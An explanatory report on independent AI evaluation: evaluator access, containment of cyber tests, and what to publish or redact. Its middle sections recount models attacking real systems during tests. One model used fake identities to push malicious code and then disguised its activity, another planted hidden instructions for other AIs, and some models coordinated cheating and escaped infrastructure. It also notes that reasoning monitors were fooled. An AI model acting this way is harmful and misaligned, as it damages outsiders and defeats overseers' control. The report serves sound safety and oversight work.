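| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
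| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. An evaluator with "access to checkpoints" may still be unable to inspect those weights. METR's terms, for instance, refer to sampling the checkpoints, which means sending them prompts and collecting the answers. Sampling helps METR track how unwanted behavior develops during training, but it is still black-box access to each version.

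Goodfire is the only one of the four whose published task is to analyze model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work is the clearest case of access to internals at OpenAI, but it also looks the least like an independent audit. It could still improve the company's models, and it shows that OpenAI can let outside interpretability researchers work on them.

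The other pilots are short. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should give later evaluators a useful record of the company's limits on access.

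Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access that doesn't include weights or activations. Transluce, which isn't taking payment from OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but Transluce and OpenAI haven't agreed on the details.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the program far weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's description supports them on employee-like access. But OpenAI is offering more than it did in the summer, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant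 infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues also note that the size of the incident forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In that investigation, limited access weakened a safety assessment, and the effect is documented. The limits came from a company's decisions and a lack of staff, and no public account attributes them to a law. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that companies explain any request they refuse. For interpretability research, the natural comparison is the company's own interpretability team.

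### Are open-weight models a good enough substitute?

Researchers may not need a company's permission if they can download a model that is only a few months behind the best closed ones. SecureBio estimated the gap at about four months. With an open model, researchers can read and change every activation, compute any gradient and fine-tune freely. Other teams can repeat the work on exactly the same weights years later, which no closed developer guarantees. Theft is not a concern either, because the weights are already public.

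This makes open models the best choice for developing methods and studying questions about language models in general, such as whether a technique for deleting dangerous knowledge really deletes it, or whether a probe can detect deception on subjects it wasn't trained on. A researcher who needs a slightly better model to answer such a question can usually wait for the next open release. Giving dozens of academic groups access to closed weights for this work would add many opportunities for theft and teach them little that they couldn't learn from an open model.

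Open models are a poor substitute for studying a particular closed model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault appeared in an early version, and OpenAI had changed the model about a week after SecureBio reported it. Studying another company's weights would not have revealed the fault. Two models can have similar scores and still differ in their training data, refusals and any hidden behaviors learned in training. A probe that works on one may fail on the other, so researchers have to check it again on the model they want to evaluate.

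The gap of a few months is also misleading for this purpose, because it compares publicly available models, and developers run stronger models internally before releasing them. Someone who studies only open models will learn about the dangers of these stronger models after the companies have been using them for some time.

Most interpretability research can therefore be done on open weights, but auditing a closed model requires access to that model. Research on open models can support these audits. An outside team can build a probe on an open model and publish how often it fails. The developer can then fit the same probe to its closed model, on its own computers, while the outside team chooses the test cases and receives the scores. Nobody copies the weights, and the developer shares only a small amount of data.

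The team has to trust the developer to run the right model and report every score, which is the weak point of this arrangement. An embedded evaluator could watch the run and confirm both. That would be a modest use of employee-like access, and it would let many outside researchers test their methods on a closed model while only a few vetted people have direct access to it.

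## Keeping a test from causing harm

In a realistic cyber test, testers give an agent hacking tools and let it work for hours without help, usually with the developer's filters off. The closer these conditions are to a real attack, the more the testers learn, but the more damage the agent can do if it reaches a real system.

Testers run agents in sandboxes, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behavior. Code that the agent writes runs inside the sandbox and should reach nothing else unless the testers allow it. A sandbox with no outside connection is safest, but it prevents the agent from downloading software, looking things up and studying its targets online, as real attackers do. An agent with those connections can also reach real systems.

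Long tests add to the danger. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company that builds cyber tests, found that evaluators need to give recent models large computing budgets to see what the models can do. An agent with a large budget may still be working after the staff have gone home.

### What happened at UK AISI

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, with a new one. It tested seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in all. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

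In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow.

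One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Runs that the testers had set up separately could thus influence one another. This makes the rate of nine in 43 hard to interpret, since some agents may have gone beyond the task only because an earlier one had made it easier.

The activity began on Saturday, July 25. On Tuesday morning, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. By then, some of the activity had gone unnoticed for about three days. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour.

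The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a "limited real-world effect". It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. The institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

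### Tests that should have been offline

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which led Anthropic to begin searching its own past cyber tests for similar incidents two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. In September, it reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as serious.

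All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Did it stop? | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abandon the task but couldn't | Unauthorized access, which Anthropic's preliminary view ranks no worse than the other cases |
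| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, in four runs | No, even after recognizing that the company was real | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | No | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model got into a security company's systems |
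| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real | Unauthorized access |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and the earliest of the others in April, so some went unnoticed for months. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the first three organizations affected, and neither had detected the intrusion. A tester can't assume that an old test stayed contained just because nobody complained.

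OpenAI had a similar problem with a test supplied by Irregular. Hexnode, a software company, reports that a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access and that the fictional challenge shared its name with a real domain. The model then attacked the live website at that domain. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers' tests.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

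### Comparing the causes

UK AISI chose to connect its agents to the internet, while Anthropic connected Claude by mistake, so the two errors need different remedies. UK AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and Irregular had meant to isolate their tests but failed to check that they had. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

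Isolation alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Live oversight might have limited that incident and the others. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal its open connection sooner. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the break-in, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

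Poor instructions also contributed. In some of UK AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, UK AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Anthropic did not specify which systems were in scope in any of its four prompts.

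Anthropic took longer to decide how much the models were to blame. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and kept describing what it found as simulated. In September it withdrew that assessment, saying it had relied too much on the model's own account of what it believed.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Clear limits in the prompt would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but an approver couldn't have relied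 on them with Mythos 5.

UK AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions from simulated copies of their own test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Newer models do better but still need containment. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger to real people. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems, so such statements offer little reassurance.

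A tester usually can't fix the model before testing it, because the test is meant to find out what the model does. But the tester can control the environment, so the environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves badly. UK AISI (2026) now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### UK AISI's pause and partial restart

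After the incident UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised to make three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access.** Testers must now justify connecting an agent, where access used to be the default in cyber tests. The institute is also building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations.
- **Monitoring.** New systems watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
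- **Test design.** Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. Extra checks should confirm that the intended solution works.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the institute had made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. The pause, which no law required, had lasted about two months. It is one of the few delays to safety testing that a tester has publicly documented.

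UK AISI calls these changes the first phase, and its use of "most" implies that some tests had not restarted. In August it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior and settling the scope of an independent review by METR. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. AISI wants to help develop better ones but isn't trying to make them mandatory.

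UK AISI had been working on sandbox security before July. In March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In early July it described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. But the agents in the July incident didn't need to break out, because the testers had given them a connection. A security review should therefore examine what an agent is allowed to do as carefully as what it might do by breaking the rules.

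### Questions to ask before a run

Whoever approves a cyber test should get written answers to these questions, along with the evidence behind them:

1. **What does the agent need from the internet?** If it needs only software and manuals, the testers can copy them into the sandbox beforehand. If it needs a live connection, they should list the permitted addresses and block the rest.
2. **Who checked that the isolation works?** Someone should try to reach the outside from every machine the agent can use, including those run by a supplier, and repeat the check after any change.
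3. **Do any fictional names or addresses belong to someone real?** This takes minutes to check, and shared names played a part in both the Opus 4.7 case and OpenAI's test with Irregular.
4. **Has anyone solved the task by the intended route?** If nobody has, the agent may be looking for a solution that doesn't exist.
5. **Does the agent know its limits, and can it stop?** The prompt should name the systems in scope and tell the agent how to end the run if it gets stuck. Testers should try that exit themselves, since the early version of Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its task.
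6. **Who is watching, and can they stop the run alone?** Anthropic's incident runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even the shortest would outlast an ordinary working day.
7. **Can one run affect another?** Accounts, files and messages left by one agent should be gone before the next one starts.
8. **Whom will the testers call if something goes wrong?** They need the names of people at the developer, the supplier and the main online services, and logs that the agent can't alter.

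The approver can also require a pilot. If each run has a one in five chance of an unsanctioned action, roughly the rate for Mythos 5 at UK AISI, ten runs will include at least one such action about 89% of the time. A team that reviews ten transcripts before starting the other hundred will probably catch a problem that common. A pilot won't catch rare failures, though, and it must also run under full containment.

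### Signs that containment is failing

Traffic to an address that isn't on the approved list is the clearest sign that a test is exceeding its limits, and the monitoring system should stop the run automatically when it detects any. Testers should also step in if an agent opens accounts, writes to people or leaves messages for other agents. An unexplained outage on shared machines is a reason to stop related runs until someone knows the cause, as the warning before the Hugging Face break-in shows.

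A successful result can also be a warning. If an agent finds the answer to a task that the testers later discover was impossible, it probably got the answer from somewhere it shouldn't have. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

When an agent writes about whether its target is real, testers have reason to check for themselves. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident when Anthropic later gave them the transcript, because they too accepted its reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviors. Testers should therefore use network records and the agent's actions to judge whether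 a run is contained, and treat its written reasoning only as an extra source of warnings.

### What isolation takes away

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that UK AISI built its own cyber ranges because the public challenges it had used lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. Its newer ranges have several operating systems, realistic networks and defensive tools. All of these can run without an internet connection, so a sealed test can still be fairly realistic.

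A sealed range is least realistic for attacks that depend on the outside world. For example, testers can't use one to find out whether an agent would deceive a real software maintainer. They can instead use consenting actors or a simulated maintainer, as in UK AISI's later work. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than the company's earlier models. This was a useful warning, obtained without putting outsiders at risk. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation.

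The loss of realism matters most when a test finds no dangerous skill. A model that breaks through a sealed range has shown such a skill even without internet access, but a model that fails may have lacked only something it could have looked up. After a failure, the testers can add the missing material to the sandbox and repeat the test before anyone considers a live connection.

The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that some experts go further and recommend air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. This is difficult for an outside evaluator testing a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's servers. A complete air gap would require moving the weights to the evaluator's building, which would lower the risk of a runaway agent but raise the risk of theft. For most outside tests, it is better to allow a single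 connection that carries only prompts to the developer and answers back. The developer already holds the weights, so it can use an air gap for its own most dangerous tests.

### Fewer tests, fewer testers or better facilities?

The case for running fewer tests is that each one can hurt someone who doesn't directly benefit from it. Serious failures seem to be rare. Anthropic's July search found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The search missed one incident, so the true rate was higher, and developers run so many tests that even a rare failure will recur.

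Running fewer tests would also have hidden the problem. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and the company had already given the model to selected partners by the time UK AISI tested it. The same behavior could appear outside a test, where nobody may be looking for it. There is a good case for dropping repeated runs that won't affect any decision, and for postponing a dangerous test until its containment works. But nothing in the incidents suggests that developers should stop looking for these abilities.

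Restricting the work to fewer organizations would not have prevented these failures, which happened at a government institute, several of the largest AI developers and a specialist supplier. A small evaluator with weaker security might do worse, so permission to run an agent without safeguards should depend on whether someone has checked its containment. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners who want to test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These are reasonable as long as they concern security and aren't used to exclude unwelcome testers. If Britain's institute loses access to new models, as Kelly reported it might, developers will lose the tester that found Mythos 5's most deceptive behavior.

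Better facilities are the most convincing way to keep tests from causing harm. CSIS wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and access for independent evaluators. Shared ranges would let a small group run a test that it could not contain on its own, and would let skilled security staff defend one place instead of twenty. But Irregular's tests show that an error in a shared facility can affect everyone who uses it. An independent red team would need to attack a public range regularly, and the range's operators would have to tell every user about any failure.

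### Who is liable to an outsider

A model can't be sued, so anyone harmed by a test has to seek redress from the organizations behind it, which may include the developer, the evaluator and the company that built the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's July account describe notifying the people affected and helping to put things right, but neither mentions compensation.

Hacking laws are poorly suited to accidents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access, and the basic offense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know the access is unauthorized. A company that believed its test was offline could deny both intent and knowledge. A tester who knowingly connected an agent to the internet and told it to attack a simulated target would have a weaker defense, but could still say it never intended the agent to access anyone else's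 systems.

Negligence is the more natural claim. The outsider would have to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the loss. Courts in both countries often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The main cost of a break-in may be paying specialists to investigate it, so an outsider with a strong complaint could recover little.

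The incidents have made it harder for the next tester to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two announcements in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Several more cases have followed. A court deciding what counts as reasonable care in 2027 could ask why a tester had not checked its internet connections or watched the run, when UK AISI and Anthropic had both published those lessons.

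Negligence claims against government testers raise separate legal questions. UK AISI is part of a government department, and British law has allowed negligence claims against the Crown since 1947. The US government also accepts some negligence claims, but not those over policy judgments or the actions of independent contractors. An American agency might argue that allowing internet access was a policy judgment, and a victim of a test run by a contractor might have to sue the contractor instead.

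A contract between the developer and the evaluator can decide which of them pays, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue either one. It should also specify who will notify victims, keep the logs and carry insurance. It would be fairest for the organizations running the test to promise in advance to pay an outsider's reasonable cleanup costs, without proof of negligence, because they chose the risk and the outsider did not. A small nonprofit could not make that promise alone, so the developer that wants its model tested should cover the costs or pay for the insurance.

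## Deciding what to publish

A contained test still produces a report, and someone has to decide who may read it. Suppose a team concludes that a new model can't help anyone get dangerous DNA past a supplier's checks. Publishing every question, answer and score would let outsiders check the work instead of having to trust the conclusion alone, but someone who wants to buy the DNA could study that material too.

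A full report can also create what biosecurity specialists call an attention hazard, by pointing attackers to an idea they had overlooked or to the model with the weakest safeguards. It can also make the test unreliable if the published questions end up in training data.

Evaluators can lose control of their questions even if they publish nothing, because the developer of a closed model normally receives the questions in readable form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August report by thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, on a method for hiding the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, so using it on a frontier model may be much harder.

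### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed rules for reporting biological tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who may see it:

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks |
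| 2 | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed accounts of how an attack could happen, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation, and how testers improved the model's performance |
| 3 | People who need it to deal with the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

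The results can move an item to a stricter tier. For example, a report should normally name the model, but not if that would direct attackers to an unreleased model with a serious, unrepaired weakness. The evaluator can tell second-tier readers that such a weakness exists without identifying the model or the method. The evaluator can then share the details more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

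This is sensible for a single dangerous finding, but across many reports the public would learn most about the safest models. The Forum relays the view of some experts that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a capability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Attackers could also notice the difference. If a developer published example questions for three models but not for the fourth, they might guess that the fourth had crossed the threshold. Deciding the format of the public report before the test would avoid some of these problems.

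The tiers also combine safety concerns with commercial ones. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse, and it puts custom benchmarks in the second tier partly because companies own them. A reader who knows only that something is in the second tier can't tell which kind of concern applied.

The Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted experts or keep them fully private. Active Site nevertheless published its laboratory trial at length, which was much easier because the participants worked with a harmless virus. A proxy task can therefore make a test easier to publish as well as safer to run.

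### STREAM and AEF-1

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its results can follow STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. They wanted readers to be able to judge a test without repeating it.

Under STREAM, the developer explains which threat the test concerns and what score, if any, would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. The developer also gives the number and type of questions, one example with the model's response, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and what testers did to get the model's best performance. It reports the average score with a measure of uncertainty, and either compares the score with human performance or explains why there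 is no comparison.

In the last part of the checklist, the developer states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. These details about the developer's judgment are unlikely to teach anyone about weapons, and they are useful to a reader who suspects that a company rushed.

A developer may leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. This is the main advantage over the Forum's tiers, which let trusted experts see sensitive material but don't require any of them to vouch for it publicly.

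The third party has to be willing, competent and able to receive the material. These conditions can be hard to meet because UK AISI can't count on access to new American models and CAISI's freedom to publish is uncertain. A US developer might also need export approval to send the most sensitive details to the UK. Even a report that fully meets the STREAM standard can describe a poor test, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the reporting rather than the evaluation.

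The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has a standard for the assessment as a whole, called AEF-1. It covers the evaluator's independence, access and disclosures. SecureBio compared its GPT-6.2 Astra assessment with AEF-1 and included the comparison in its full report. It also disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but that SecureBio kept control of the methods. This information is useful, although SecureBio was checking its own compliance.

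The same assessment shows how much an evaluator can publish without revealing a hazard. SecureBio described the versions it tested and reported their scores, but it did not print the hazardous requests. It told OpenAI about the missing refusals before launch. It told the public on December 2, two weeks after the repaired model went on sale, which was too late for attackers to use the version without them.

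### The 2025 study of DNA screening

Researchers led by a team at Microsoft faced a harder decision when they found a weakness in the software that many companies use to check DNA orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*, tested whether four of these screening tools would recognize dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The researchers ran the tools on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. They worked entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

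One tool missed more than three quarters of the redesigned versions. Before publishing this, the team told the US government, DNA suppliers and the makers of the screening software, and worked with them on a fix. After the update, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work. The study appeared in October 2025, about two years after the work began.

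Comparing the two headline figures directly exaggerates the improvement. The first is the worst tool's result on all the redesigned versions, while the second is an average for only the most worrying ones. The remaining 3% could still matter, but nobody knows how many of the designs would work, since finding out would mean making them.

Publishing the sequences and code would have helped other researchers check the study and improve the software. It would also have given attackers a set of designs already sorted by whether they passed. The team therefore gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit, which divides it into tiers by hazard. Applicants say who they are, where they work and why they want the data. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The plan lets IBBIS relax the restrictions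 later and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the open data that journals usually expect. It is a good precedent, because Microsoft can't deny critics the data by ignoring their emails. IBBIS isn't fully independent, though, since it develops free screening software and one of its staff co-authored the study. A panel with no connection to the research would be a better judge of requests from people who want to challenge it.

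The delay also left most people who relied on DNA screening unaware of the weakness for about two years. That much secrecy would be hard to defend for a fault in one company's chatbot, which the company can often repair in days, but this fix had to reach several software makers and their customers.

### What companies can remove from an evaluator's report

An outside evaluator usually signs an agreement that lets the developer review its report before publication. The terms vary, as does how companies use them. For example, MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report on the August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but that the investigators said it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

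| Assessment | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Redact | No cuts that mattered to the conclusions |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Redact or block publication | No redactions |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any nonpublic information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
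| OpenAI's four embedded assessments, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | The assessments are still under way |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They read only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

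METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic left METR's review intact, but its earlier cuts to its own report had given the public too favorable a picture of its monitoring, and readers know this only because METR was free to mention it.

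Anthropic now has less formal power over METR under the arrangement it announced on October 15. It cannot veto METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), but it can still require narrow redactions. For its November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

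Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR published a table listing the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine the published benchmark analysis but not much of the other evidence.

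The loss of the veto therefore didn't produce a more open report, probably because METR had seen much more. In October it reviewed a document that Anthropic had written at least partly for outside readers, while in November it drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Evaluators with deeper access tend to see more that the company wants to hide, so they need stronger publication rights as their access improves.

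OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators also let the company ask them to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if an evaluator has found a weakness that attackers could use before the company repairs it. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, particularly if it lasts until after a product launch. An evaluator should ask for a fixed limit on its length and for the right to say publicly that the company requested it.

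A company can also influence a report by narrowing what the evaluator studies. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed this change, which a summary of redactions alone would not have shown because METR had not reached a conclusion that could be redacted.

### Public safety and company interests

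Companies often give two different reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. The evidence that publication could help malicious actors is much stronger for biological tests than for reports on how a company develops its models.

An answer key about handling a dangerous virus is hazardous no matter who owns it. Most of the evaluators who keep such questions private have no product to protect, and the *Science* team put its designs under outside control. They may sometimes be too cautious, but it is hard to see how anyone profits from keeping the questions secret.

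The reasons for withholding information can be different when a company reports on its own practices. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four and public safety for one. This is a small sample, but most of the cuts protected the company. Even so, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without teaching the public much about the risk, though it believed the company could safely have released part of one.

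The November redactions are harder to classify. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic clearly has a commercial interest in doing so, but its chief executive has also argued that the whole industry is moving too fast, and anyone who agrees could see a faster rival as a danger to the public. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the cuts with a similar argument but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

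McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for a result that shows how fast Anthropic is moving without revealing its methods. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

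The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out how uncertain that guess was. The omission seems more convenient than necessary, because the uncertainty was important to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development, and disclosing it would not have taught a competitor how to train a model. Anthropic presumably agreed in the end, since it had the right to redact METR's work and these details are now public.

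Secrecy can also make other companies less safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from publications. If a company keeps a better way to monitor its agents secret, its rivals may go on using a worse one. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgment on difficult questions.

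Companies in other industries have given the public some reason to be suspicious. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. Nothing comparable has come to light in an AI company's safety report, but people outside Merck couldn't see the problem at the time either, so a company's own assurance about what it has withheld isn't enough.

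### How to judge a redaction

In its March review, METR asked four questions about Anthropic's redactions. What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? Was its stated reason accurate? Did its interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? And did the missing material affect any of METR's disagreements with the report? On the second question, METR found two labels imprecise. One passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and the passage removed for public safety also concerned the company's own security.

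METR could answer these questions because it had read the missing passages. Other readers have to rely on less direct signs, and the most useful is a statement from an independent person who has seen the full text. That person should say whether the missing material mattered and whether it made the company look better or worse. Readers learn almost nothing from a notice that some information has been removed. Readers of the October statement know that withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so they can adjust their view without learning how to get past the monitors.

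An outside reviewer needs to be credible. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's record of publicly criticizing Anthropic adds to its credibility. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

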